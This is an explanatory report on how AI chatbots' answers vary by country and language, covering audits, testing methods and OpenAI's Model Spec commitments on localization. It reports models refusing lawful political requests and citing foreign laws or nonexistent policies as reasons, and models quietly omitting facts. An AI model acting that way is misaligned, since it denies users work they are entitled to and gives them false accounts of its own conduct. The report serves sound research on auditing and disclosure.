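# Disclosure and Transparency Reporting for Regional Differences in AI Model Behaviour

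## What is regional variation in an AI model's behaviour, and what can be disclosed about it?

Regional variation in an AI model's behaviour is a systematic difference in the answers of one model or product, linked to the user's location, the language of the conversation or the country being discussed. Developers, the companies that train the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, offer the same few models in countries with very different laws, languages and politics. Laws require some of the resulting differences, developers choose others, and some are unintended. Disclosure means reporting these differences to users, the public or officials who can check them.

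Suppose users in two countries ask the same chatbot what legal rights gay people have in their country and what campaigners want to change. One country bans "promoting" homosexuality and the other does not. The user in the country without the ban gets a full answer. In the other country, the chatbot could respond in four ways. It could give the same full answer, perhaps because the developer thinks the law does not cover factual replies. It could decline and cite the law as the reason. It could decline with a stock line about being unable to help with this topic. Or it could write three fluent paragraphs on the country's marriage law that leave out the pending court case, the campaign groups and the ban itself.

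The case is invented, but it resembles a reported plan at OpenAI. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news outlet Semafor, reports that OpenAI plans to adapt ChatGPT to local laws that prohibit some content, and to tell users when a restriction applies. The article's example is a question about gay rights where promotion is banned. (The article is mainly about a separate version of ChatGPT planned for the government of the United Arab Emirates.) Of the three restricted answers, only the legal notice tells the user why the answer differs. The stock refusal shows that something is missing, but the cause could equally be a government, a company rule or a technical fault. The smooth answer gives the user no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

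### Why answers differ

A legal restriction is a limit that a developer adopts to comply with a law or official order in a particular place. China's rules explicitly require providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, according to *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

Developer policy covers what the company decides without any law requiring it. A policy with the same wording everywhere can still affect countries differently. For example, a rule against mocking religious figures would matter far more to the politics of some countries than others. Policy can also be hard to separate from law. Where a company faces penalties for blocking too little and none for blocking too much, Liu and colleagues expect it to block more than the state asks, because a broad limit is cheaper to build than a precise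 one. A company may even restrict answers to avoid trouble with a government that has made no specific request, a practice known as anticipatory compliance. These restrictions are awkward to disclose because there is no request to report.

Cultural or linguistic adaptation is, in principle, the most benign cause. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. OpenAI says such localization may affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. In the gay-rights example, that limit would allow local legal terms and a less blunt tone, but softening the tone could easily lead the model to omit the court case, which the limit would not allow.

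Training data can also cause regional differences that nobody intended, even without a rule about any country. The University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) summarises an audit of 20.3 million ChatGPT queries in which the model tended to pick richer regions, such as the United States and Western Europe, as "smarter" or "happier". The researchers attribute this pattern to a written record that favours places with extensive English-language coverage.

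These causes are hard to tell apart from outside. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, found differences in how ten commercial models handled criticism of different governments, but could not establish why. It said the differences could have come from biases in the data, the interplay of training methods, deliberate restrictions or any mixture of these.

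### Where a difference can enter

A developer can implement the same legal restriction by training the model, by instructing it, or by blocking its answers after it generates them. The choice affects what the developer can disclose, because only some of these methods leave records.

Training begins with a very large body of text, much of it from the web. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched two open collections of such text for pages from state media, which range from the BBC to Russia's RT. State media supplied 17.8% of all pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian, and outlets under government control accounted for nearly 60% of those pages in each language. The state-media share was only 0.2% in Chinese, because there is so much other Chinese text. It was also tiny in English, but controlled outlets rose from 39% of English state-media pages in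 2013 to 93% in 2025. (Those figures apply 2025 labels to every year; with 2022 labels the rise is from 33% to 82%.) The last jump in the controlled outlets' share required no decision by a developer, since it came mostly from independent publishers blocking web crawlers while controlled outlets largely stayed open.

Such text can change a model's answers. Li and colleagues cite a *Nature* study by Hannah Waight and others, which found that further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government. LiFO's Greek news report *Νέα μελέτη δείχνει ότι τα μεγάλα AI μοντέλα δυσκολεύονται να κριτικάρουν* gives an example from the study. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT replied that it is generally not considered one, while its reply in Chinese was more ambiguous. Users cannot see the text a model was trained on. The developer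 can count the sources in its own collection, but cannot tell from the count what the model learned from them.

In post-training, the next stage, the developer teaches the model how to respond, including which requests to decline. According to Albergotti, OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to local markets at this stage because retraining a whole model would cost too much. Users see only the finished behaviour. The developer also knows what it meant to teach, but not necessarily what the model learned. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training can inadvertently instil behaviour that contradicts the company's own rules, and that no training covers every situation. A limit that post-training puts in the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is copied with the model, whereas a limit in the surrounding software applies only to the service that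 runs that software. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in which censorship-like behaviour persisted across languages and carried over to smaller models derived from it.

A system message is a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation. It might tell a chatbot which country the user is in and which subjects need care there. Users may not know that such messages exist, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models, adds that a business building its own product on the model may not know either. This layer is the simplest to disclose because the developer already has the exact text, which is short and in plain language.

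Many chatbots also search the web and base their answers on what they find. Li and colleagues tested this on territorial disputes and found that when the system retrieved a country's state media, its answers moved toward that country's claims. The effect was strongest with English-language outlets aimed at foreigners. If the product shows its links, users can inspect the sources it used but can't see the pages the search didn't select, though the developer can record both.

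An output filter is separate software that blocks or replaces an answer before the user sees it. Similar software can stop a question before it reaches the model. The effects of both can be quite visible. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) put 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored to DeepSeek-R1 in February and March 2025. The service returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" for four of them and a blank for eight. Outsiders can use such traces to guess which layer was responsible, and *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) sorts refusals into errors, canned texts and refusals that the model itself generates. The developer does not need to guess, because it wrote the filter's rules and can log every time one is triggered.

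The crudest form of regional variation is withholding a feature or a model in some places. Users find it missing, often without being told why, but the developer necessarily has a list of what is withheld and where, and sometimes publishes it. OpenAI's release notes, as copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), state that GPT-6.1 Terra does not support processing inside the United Arab Emirates and that workspaces set up for processing there keep the older GPT-5.6 Terra for now. Two customers of the same product can therefore get different answers because they are using different models.

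### Four ways to disclose it

A published rulebook sets out in advance how the developer intends its models to behave. The fullest kind is a model specification such as OpenAI's. A user who gets an odd refusal can consult it to judge whether the refusal is a fault or a policy. But OpenAI says its specification describes the model and not the entire product, so a new output filter could restrict answers without any change to the specification. The text also changes over time (OpenAI reorganised it on 29 October 2026), so anyone who wants to know which rule applied on a given day needs the dated version.

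An in-response notice is a statement inside an answer that the answer omits or adds something, and why. It reaches the affected person at the moment it matters, but only if the system detects that a restriction applies. This is easy for a filter and hard for a tendency that training has spread through the whole model. The notice must also be true, and the Oversight Board warns that the reasons models give are not a reliable explanation of their behaviour. It found models citing general policies that, as far as it could tell, did not exist. When it asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro for a flyer against the King of Thailand, the model refused and cited lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to a monarch, although the request came from an Australian address. Such a refusal looks like a legal notice but may not reflect a legal restriction. A notice is evidence of a restriction if the developer's software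 attaches it when a known rule is triggered, but not if the model generates it by itself.

A periodic report, usually called a transparency report, is a company's public account of government requests or restrictions and its responses to them. It can show patterns that no single user sees, such as which governments made requests and how often the company agreed. Counting is harder than on social media because one order might affect a million conversations or none. As Liu and colleagues point out, a model's restriction applies to every possible wording of a request, whereas a platform's applies to a particular post.

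In confidential reporting, a developer gives a regulator or an independent auditor information that it will not or is not allowed to publish, such as filter rules or an order it must keep secret. The public then has to trust the recipient. If the recipient belongs to the government that demanded the restriction, the people affected by the restriction learn nothing from the report.

| Cause of the difference | Published rulebook | In-response notice | Periodic report | Confidential reporting |
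|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal restriction | General policy on local laws | The law and the type of content missing | Government requests and responses, by country | The orders themselves and how the developer applied them |
| Developer policy | The rule, if the developer publishes it | That a company rule applied | Changes to the rules; how often filters fire | Internal rules and system messages |
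| Cultural or linguistic adaptation | What may change and what may not | A label on the localized version | A list of localized versions | Post-training instructions and test results |
| Unintended effect of training data | Only the intended behaviour, as a yardstick | Nothing, since no rule fires | Test results by country and language | Test results and the make-up of the data |

Disclosure is weakest for the variation in the bottom row, because a developer cannot give notice of a difference it does not know about. Finding such differences requires testing the model country by country and language by language.

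### Why an omission is harder to notice than a refusal

A person who meets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but a reader can notice an omission only if they already know the missing fact, and people mostly ask chatbots about things they do not know. Clear, authoritative writing makes this worse because it feels reliable, as Mehmeti (2026) observes in *When chatbots become ‘answer engines’*. Refusals and omissions also leave no public trace, and an omission may go unnoticed by anyone. Liu and colleagues note that researchers can find and count deleted posts, while only the user who encounters a refusal sees it.

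Qiu and colleagues got round this because DeepSeek-R1 returned its intermediate reasoning along with the final answer. In 72 of their 646 cases, the reasoning contained at least one key word from the prompt and the answer contained none. There were 12 outright refusals. Twenty comparison topics unrelated to Chinese politics produced neither result. They also fed R1's reasoning to a sister model and used its answers as the expected ones. Compared with these, R1's answers tended to leave out references to government accountability and civic mobilisation. The key-word test is crude, because an answer can lose every key word through paraphrase, or keep them all and omit the fact that matters. One of the published examples is so far off topic that any reader would notice, but the smoother omission in the gay-rights example could pass such a test.

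The method also works only when the model's reasoning is visible. Under the 2025 *Model Spec*, some of OpenAI's models reason in hidden text that users see at most in summary. Outsiders therefore cannot run the same comparison on those models, though OpenAI could.

Many audits therefore fall back on the refusal rate, the share of test prompts that a model declines to answer. This figure depends on what the auditor counts as a refusal. The Oversight Board counted a satirical poem with no criticism in it as a refusal, but under a narrower definition it would have counted as an answer. Liu and colleagues found that when they switched to Chinese, non-compliance shifted from open refusal toward deflection, which an auditor who counted only open refusals would have recorded as greater openness.

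## How much do answers vary by country and language, and how is that measured?

Answers can vary with the user's location, the language of the question or the country discussed, and a test that changes one of these reveals little about the other two. In the gay-rights example, a tester could vary only the location by sending the same English question about Hungary from Budapest and from Toronto. From Toronto, the tester could then vary the language by asking about Hungary in English and in Hungarian, or vary the country discussed by asking in English about Hungary and about Canada. A headline that chatbots "refuse more in repressive countries" could refer to any of these three differences.

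Comparing locations matters most for legal restrictions, because a law normally governs what a service may show to people in a particular place. This comparison also has the least evidence. Most researchers have instead changed the country or the language, which they can do from one place.

### Changing the country discussed

The Oversight Board's study of July 2026 varied the country that requests were about and kept the user's location and language fixed. In March 2026 its researchers sent seven kinds of request to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three were for yes-or-no opinions on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, whether the user should support them, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against them. The last two were for an argument justifying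 violence against the target and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

The researchers chose five countries that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each country they named four targets (a leader, a high office, a governing institution and the government as a whole). They sent every request five times, for a total of 14,000, and got 13,524 answers after technical failures. All requests were in English and came from an Australian internet address, and the models ran mainly on servers in the United States.

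The models refused 14% of requests for critical material about permissive countries and 34% about restrictive ones. The other requests showed no such gap. Models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups, and declined the violent requests 94% of the time for permissive countries and 92% for restrictive ones. In the Board's statistical analysis, which allows for differences between individual models, countries and targets, the odds of refusing critical material were 8.6 times higher for restrictive countries (95% interval about 2.8 to 27). The interval is wide at least partly because the thousands of answers cover only ten countries.

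The averages hide very large differences between models. The Board's text gives both rates for eight of the ten:

| Model | Refused, permissive countries | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

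Google's Gemini 3 Pro has a gap of 29 points between the two groups, but its Gemini 3 Flash has none, so company policy alone does not explain the gap. GPT-5.2 refused fairly often but almost equally for both groups, a pattern that a general rule against political campaigning might produce. Claude Opus 4 refused often everywhere, with a rate of 47.5% for Chile, Japan, the UK and the US combined, and 82.5% for Taiwan.

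Taiwan is awkward for any simple explanation based on speech laws. It protects political speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Turkey is awkward in the other direction, since Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each wrote all five flyers against President Erdoğan but refused all five against the King of Cambodia. The models may be responding to how sensitive a subject seems in their training, with speech laws as only one part of that. (The Board's table on Taiwan also seems to have an error. It lists a 25% refusal rate for Gemini 3 Flash, which according to the text refused nothing. If the labels of some rows have slipped, the table's averages match the rates that the text gives for five models. The row for Claude Sonnet 4 agrees with the text as it stands.)

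Llama 4 Maverick often refused with only "I can't help with that." Other refusals mentioned safety, the sensitivity of the subject or a supposed company policy. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer against Erdoğan on the grounds that its rule covered any political figure "regardless of country", but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

Some refusals cited foreign law, as in the Thai case described earlier. DeepSeek-V3 declined to write a flyer against the Saudi government partly because it could violate Saudi laws on public discourse and assembly. Llama 4 Maverick warned that material against Xi Jinping could be illegal in some places, including China. None of these laws applied to a user in Australia. The Board gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane who want a flyer about events in China or Saudi Arabia and may lawfully hand it out.

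When models did give opinions, these also differed between permissive and restrictive countries. Models were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. Concern for the user's safety may explain much of this combination. Of 232 answers advising against protest in restrictive countries, 133 included reasoning that mentioned "risk", compared with 18 of 145 for permissive countries. A few models that seldom refused supplied most of these answers, so the pattern is weaker evidence about the other models.

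The study varied the country discussed but not the user's location, so it cannot show what someone in Bangkok or Riyadh would see, and the Board says it was not designed to. It also could not identify causes, because the restrictive and permissive countries differ in many ways besides their speech laws, including how much English-language text exists about them. The researchers switched off the hosting companies' content filters and queried the models directly, so the figures do not describe any particular chatbot.

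### Changing the language

The most thorough evidence on language is the *Nature* paper mentioned earlier, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It combines six studies to trace how government-controlled news influences a chatbot's answers.

They first searched CulturaX, a large open collection of web pages used for training, for Chinese documents that shared long runs of words with news the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million, which is 1.64% of the Chinese documents and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was higher among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, reaching almost 24% for one search term. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer that blocked those sites would still take in most of this text.

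Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether the models had memorised phrases from state-coordinated media. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the wider Chinese web.

The third study tested whether such text changes a model. The researchers further trained Llama 2, a model with public weights, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or ordinary web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to Chinese questions favoured the Chinese government more than the original model's did almost 80% of the time. The other two sets shifted answers in the same direction, but less strongly. Chinese-language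 text might be friendlier to China even without state control, but the extra effect of the scripted news is harder to explain that way. Companies train their models differently, however, and text that a model sees last may have an unusually strong effect.

In the fourth study, the researchers asked commercial models the same questions in English and Chinese. Nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into the same language, and chose the one more favourable to China's government. They picked the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was close to the 50% expected by chance. When a language model was the judge, the figure for questions about China was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. A fifth study found the same pattern in answers to questions that real users had asked about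 Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models' answers in its language favoured the government compared with their answers in English. This is only a correlation, and the judges of the answers came from the same companies as the models. The pattern still held when the researchers used Chinese or Spanish instead of English as the comparison language. The original models are now old, but the researchers reran the work on newer ones and report in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that the pattern also appears in GPT-5.5, across 38 countries.

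These findings don't show that governments set out to manipulate chatbots. In the *Nature* article, the researchers say they believe the influence so far has been "indirect and unintentional", and in Good Authority they say they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past. They expect governments to try in the future. Their studies could not have shown whether the influence was deliberate, because a newspaper article written to persuade Chinese readers looks the same in a training set as one written to influence a model.

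Waight and colleagues also point out that a company could remove the language gap without removing the influence, for example by translating every question internally. A developer that reported only the difference between English and Chinese answers could then truthfully report none, even though both had the same slant.

Refusal rates also vary by language, but the pattern differs between models. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compared refusals to questions about political figures. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian. Claude and GPT refused most often in Chinese, while Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic. Some of these refusals may reflect ignorance, because the researchers sometimes counted a model's statement that it did not know the person as a refusal. A model can also recognise a politician's name in one language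 but not in another.

Changing the language of a question can unintentionally change which country it is about. Someone who asks in Spanish about the notice period for evicting a tenant has not said whether they mean Spain or Mexico, so the model must assume a legal system or ask. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) audits these assumptions in seven American and Chinese models. To test the effect of language alone, every question has to name the country, because otherwise correct answers about two different legal systems will look like bias.

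### Chinese models and other models

A fourth kind of test compares models by where their developers are based. Its results are easy to mistake for regional variation, but if DeepSeek and ChatGPT disagree about China, that doesn't show that either one changes its answers by country or language.

The Oversight Board's results show why refusals alone are a poor basis for this comparison. DeepSeek's two models had refusal gaps close to those of Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, and they almost never declined to give an opinion. But all 60 of DeepSeek-V3's opinions about Chinese authorities were favourable, as were 84% of DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 2% for Grok 4 Fast and 3% for Claude Sonnet 4, although Claude gave only 31 clear answers. DeepSeek-R1 was favourable about Turkey's authorities only 2% of the time, so its answers do not favour restrictive governments in general.

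Peer-reviewed studies have reported broadly similar results. Waight and colleagues cite several earlier studies, including an article by Zhou and Zhang in *Scientific Reports* (2024) on GPT models in English and Chinese. By their summary, these studies found that models favour a country more when the question is in its language or when the model was developed there. They also cite a 2026 article by Buyl and others in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, whose title gives its conclusion: *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*.

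A Chinese model might also refuse more often because its developer is more cautious about everything. To separate general caution from political caution, Liu and colleagues matched 58 political prompts with 58 non-political ones of similar severity and gave them in English to four Chinese and four American models. They then compared how much more often each group refused the political prompts than the non-political ones. In an invented example, the Chinese models refuse 50% of political prompts and 30% of the others, a gap of 20 points, while the American models refuse 35% and 25%, a gap of 10 points. General caution does not explain the 10-point difference between these gaps.

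Eight models are a small sample, so Liu and colleagues check how often a gap of that size would appear if they assigned the labels "Chinese" and "American" at random. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight models as Chinese. Even if the real labels give the largest gap of all, the probability of that happening by chance is one in 70, or about 1.4%. Lowering that figure requires more models, however many prompts each one answers.

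### Changing only the user's location

We know of no study that changes only the user's country and compares a chatbot's answers, though one may exist. Some researchers have avoided the issue by keeping location constant. In *LLMs as information warriors?* (2024), an audit of chatbots' answers about Russia's war in Ukraine, the researchers sent every question from the University of Bern's network in case location mattered, but noted that it was unclear whether location affected chatbots at all.

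*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) comes closest to testing the effect of location. It used automated browsers in Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal before the European Parliament elections, and in several places in the United States before the presidential election. Each European browser was set to the local language, so location and language mostly changed together. Austria and Germany share a language, so comparing them is more useful for isolating location, and the American browsers presumably all used English. But the audit collected only 174 chatbot answers across two models and two elections, which leaves few for any one pair of places. The American locations are also all in one country, so comparing them cannot show the effect of different national laws.

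| Study | User's location | Language | Country discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board | Fixed (Australia) | Fixed (English) | Changed |
| Waight and colleagues, audit on China | Not compared | Changed | Fixed within each pair of answers |
| *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* | Not compared | Changed | Changed |
| *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, European part | Changed | Mostly changed with location | Fixed (European Parliament elections) |

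If a developer used a location filter to restrict answers only for users in one country, none of the other three studies in the table would detect it.

### How to test a disclosure

A disclosure is testable if it rules out some possible test results. Suppose a developer states that its chatbot withholds material promoting homosexuality from users in one country, as local law requires, and that no other subject is affected. If this is true, users in that country should get more refusals than users elsewhere on that subject, but no more on other subjects. A tester therefore also needs prompts on unrelated subjects, for the same reason that Liu and colleagues needed non-political ones.

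The tester should fix the wording of the prompts before seeing any answers. Each prompt should name the country it concerns, because the correct answer to a question about "my country" depends on where the user is. A question about Hungary's marriage law has the same correct answer in Budapest and Toronto. The language, account type and settings should stay the same, and each prompt should start a new conversation so that earlier questions cannot influence the answer.

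Simulating a user's location is hard because a service might infer it from the internet address, the account's registered country, the payment card or the phone's settings, and these can conflict. If a tester changes only the internet address and sees no difference, there may still be a restriction that depends on the account.

Each prompt also needs several runs, because models choose their words partly at random. In the Oversight Board's study, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a flyer against Japan's then prime minister in three of five identical attempts. A tester who asked once in each of two countries could easily have mistaken chance for a regional difference. Testers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* used 0.1, which makes answers more repeatable, while the Board used 1.0, a common default that is closer to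 ordinary use. Testers can also run the whole test twice from the same place to see how much the answers vary by chance. A regional difference should clearly exceed that variation.

Studies should record the model version as exactly as the developer states it, because everyday names are not precise enough. The Board's "Claude Opus 4" was a dated release of Opus 4.1, and its "Claude Sonnet 4" was Sonnet 4.5. Versions can also change during a study. Google replaced the model behind its chatbot between the October 2023 and May 2024 rounds of *LLMs as information warriors?*. To guard against this, testers should alternate between regions at short intervals instead of finishing one before starting the next.

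Finally, the test has to use the product that the disclosure covers. Researchers often query models through an API, a connection for software, because it is fast and easy to control. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns that such results may not hold for the chatbot. Its literature review cites work in which direct model calls and real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions gave different answers to identical prompts, because the chatbots personalise their replies. Even API answers may not reflect the model alone. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* notes that providers may add instructions or filters that the tester cannot see.

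### A worked example

Suppose a tester draws 400 prompts at random from a large pool for region A and another 400 for region B, and sends each prompt once. The chatbot refuses 48 in region A and 80 in region B, which gives refusal rates of 12% and 20%. The difference is 8 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary from one random sample to another, is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 400 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 400) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 points.

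A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 5 points, on each side of the estimate, so it runs from about 3 to 13 points. It excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but the data are consistent with both a small difference and a large one.

This calculation assumes 400 separate prompts per region. If the tester had sent 80 prompts five times each, there would still be 400 answers, but repeated answers to the same prompt tend to agree. In the extreme case where they always agree, each region has only 80 independent results, and the interval widens to about −3 to 19 points, so the same refusal rates would be compatible with no difference between regions. Repeating prompts helps measure randomness in the answers, but it doesn't replace testing a wide range of prompts.

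Sending the same 400 prompts to both regions is usually better, though it needs a different formula because the samples are no longer independent. Suppose the model refused 48 prompts in region A, and those same 48 plus 32 more in region B. The difference is still 8 points, but the interval narrows to about 5 to 11 points because the regions no longer differ by chance in which prompts they received.

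Mistakes in counting refusals matter less if they are equally common in both regions. The Board's automatic classifier caught 97.6% of refusals and correctly recognised 97.3% of other answers as non-refusals. If those rates held in both regions, a true gap of 8 percentage points would appear as about 7.6. But if a classifier misses more refusals in Hungarian than in English, it can create a false gap between them or hide a real one.

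Even a flawless test would show only that the two regions differ, not why. The extra refusals in region B could come from a legal restriction, a cautious company rule, a faulty filter or an older model, like the one OpenAI kept for some customers in the United Arab Emirates. Testing more subjects can narrow the possible causes. If the extra refusals all concern a subject that local law covers, a legal restriction becomes more likely, but anticipatory compliance would produce the same pattern. Only the developer's records could establish the cause, and outside researchers' access to them depends partly on European Union law.

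The refusal rates also don't measure the content of the chatbot's 352 answers in region A and 320 in region B. Region B's rate would still be 20% if all 320 answers left out the pending court case. Region A could even be more restricted than region B if its model omitted awkward facts instead of refusing. To check, a tester can list the facts that a good answer should contain and have graders mark which ones appear, without telling them which region each answer came from. This would catch the missing court case only if the list included it.

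## What have AI developers promised to reveal?

OpenAI appears to have made the most specific promises of any AI developer about regional variation, which also makes them the easiest to test. It has promised to tell ChatGPT users, in each affected answer, when something was left out because of a law. This promise covers the products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, but it does not clearly cover versions for schools and governments, where regional differences could be largest.

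OpenAI's promises appear in the *Model Spec*, a February 2026 post about localization and a March 2026 post about how it writes the Spec. OpenAI revises the Spec every few months. Its *Model Release Notes* record revisions in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, and the latest version dates from 29 October 2026. That version organises the rules around five values and omits most of the earlier detailed advice on style, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the new text with the old one and found that the ranking of instructions was essentially the same and that the "red lines", which contain the main promises about localization, had not changed. The October 2025 text is therefore still a reasonable guide, though OpenAI may have reworded individual rules since.

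### Who can instruct the model

OpenAI's October 2025 Spec gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. Root rules are at the top, and nothing in a conversation can override them. System rules come next, and only OpenAI can set them. It can vary them by product or by features of the user, such as age. The third level belongs to "developers", OpenAI's name for businesses that build on its models. Users come fourth. Guidelines come last, and the model can set one aside based on context alone.

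The Spec's rules also have levels, which determine who can override them. Honesty and objectivity, for example, are User-level rules, so an explicit instruction from the user can override them. A deploying business or OpenAI can also override them this way, because both rank above the user.

OpenAI could place a legal restriction at either of the top two levels of its Model Spec, Root or System. System is the more obvious choice, because that level exists to let OpenAI vary its rules. Root is also possible, since one purpose of Root rules is to prevent violations of law. According to thezvi, the latest version puts more emphasis on violations of "applicable laws". Those laws depend on the country, so even Root rules, which nobody can override, could differ from place to place.

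### An agenda of the model's own

Under the heading "Don't have an agenda", OpenAI prohibits the model from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Steering includes concealing relevant facts, leaving out certain viewpoints and refusing to engage with controversial subjects. This would seem to rule out the fluent answer in the gay-rights example, which omits the court case and the ban.

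The words "of its own" limit the promise considerably. If a government asked OpenAI to present a disputed border as settled, and OpenAI added this to the system message, the model would be following an instruction and the agenda would be the government's. The rule as written doesn't exclude this. Similarly, in one of the Spec's examples, a business instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action. OpenAI marks "No", followed by an argument against the policy, as the correct answer and a neutral reply as a violation, though it acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It generally gives businesses wide latitude to give such instructions, although some kinds of deception would break its usage policies.

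The narrower reading is probably right, because the affirmative-action example shows how OpenAI applies the rule to a real instruction. But the same rule also tells the model to act solely in support of the user's explorations, and *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which OpenAI published when it released an earlier version in February 2025, describes the aim as giving thoughtful answers to sensitive questions without promoting "any particular agenda". Someone who read only those statements could reasonably expect OpenAI to keep out a government's agenda as well.

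A Root rule called "No other objectives", which OpenAI added in September 2025, has the same limit. It confines the model to goals that follow from valid instructions, and prohibits it from pursuing goals such as revenue for OpenAI, its own survival or enforcing laws and morality. This could help against censorship that nobody ordered. An OpenAI model that cited Thai law to a user in Australia, as Gemini 3 Pro did, would arguably be enforcing a law on its own initiative. (OpenAI may not have had refusals in mind, since its examples of enforcement are whistleblowing and vigilantism.) But if a government's goal reaches the model through a system message, it does follow from a valid instruction.

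### Objectivity and omission

The objectivity rule offers more protection because it covers the content of answers, regardless of whose agenda they serve. OpenAI wants the model to rely on evidence when it answers factual questions. The model should describe the significant views on contested questions fairly, giving each attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. It should normally answer moral questions by setting out the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side, but it should state clearly that fundamental human rights violations such as slavery are wrong.

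"Acceptance" is a difficult standard for a product used all over the world. OpenAI does not specify whether the term means acceptance worldwide or where the user lives. On gay rights, the two meanings could produce very different answers, and a developer could defend either answer as balanced.

OpenAI illustrates another rule, "No topic is off limits", with an example that closely resembles regional censorship. If a user asks about Tiananmen Square, both a stock refusal and a pleasant description of the square that omits the 1989 massacre would violate the rule. The correct answer covers the protests, the massacre and China's censorship of the subject.

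However, this rule is only a guideline, and OpenAI's promise about localization protects only the rules above that level. So a localized version could drop the guideline even if no law required it. The pleasant description would probably still break the User-level rule against lying, which covers deliberately withholding facts that would materially change what the user believes. Openly refusing to discuss the massacre would be easier to defend.

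OpenAI kept the objectivity rule in October 2026. Users and deploying businesses can still explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but Infobae reports that the model should not adopt one based on a guess about what the person wants to hear. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a user who has told ChatGPT that they are a committed Democrat. They should still get both sides' arguments about a US Supreme Court decision unless they ask for a partisan view. The same reasoning ought to apply to language and location, since someone who writes in Hungarian has not asked for the Hungarian government's opinion. But OpenAI also wants style to adapt to language and culture, and it has removed most of its public guidance on style. Outsiders therefore have less text for judging whether a difference is one of tone or substance.

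### From "further transparency" to a notice in each answer

OpenAI's main promises about localization are among the "red-line principles" in the Spec's overview, which OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers. They cover what the company itself will do and are not direct instructions to the model.

Some red lines cover every deployment. OpenAI undertakes not to let anyone use its models for persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation or "eroding participation in civic processes", and it makes no exception for local law. Other red lines cover only first-party products for consumers, such as ChatGPT. For these, OpenAI makes three commitments:

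- People should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information.
- People should have transparency about the important rules and reasons behind a model's behaviour. OpenAI commits to "further transparency" when it adapts that behaviour significantly, for example through system messages or because of local laws, and especially where this could affect fundamental rights.
- Localization should never override a rule above guideline level, except for legal compliance.

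The transparency commitment is vague because OpenAI did not specify who would get the information, when they would get it or which adaptations count as significant. A single blog post a year later might have been enough to meet it. It is also unclear whether the exception for legal compliance covers only binding laws and orders or informal requests from officials too. And the commitments can conflict. If a ban on "promoting" homosexuality also covered advice to gay men about HIV, OpenAI would have to choose between obeying the law and keeping its promise to provide safety-critical information, and the Spec has no rule for making that choice.

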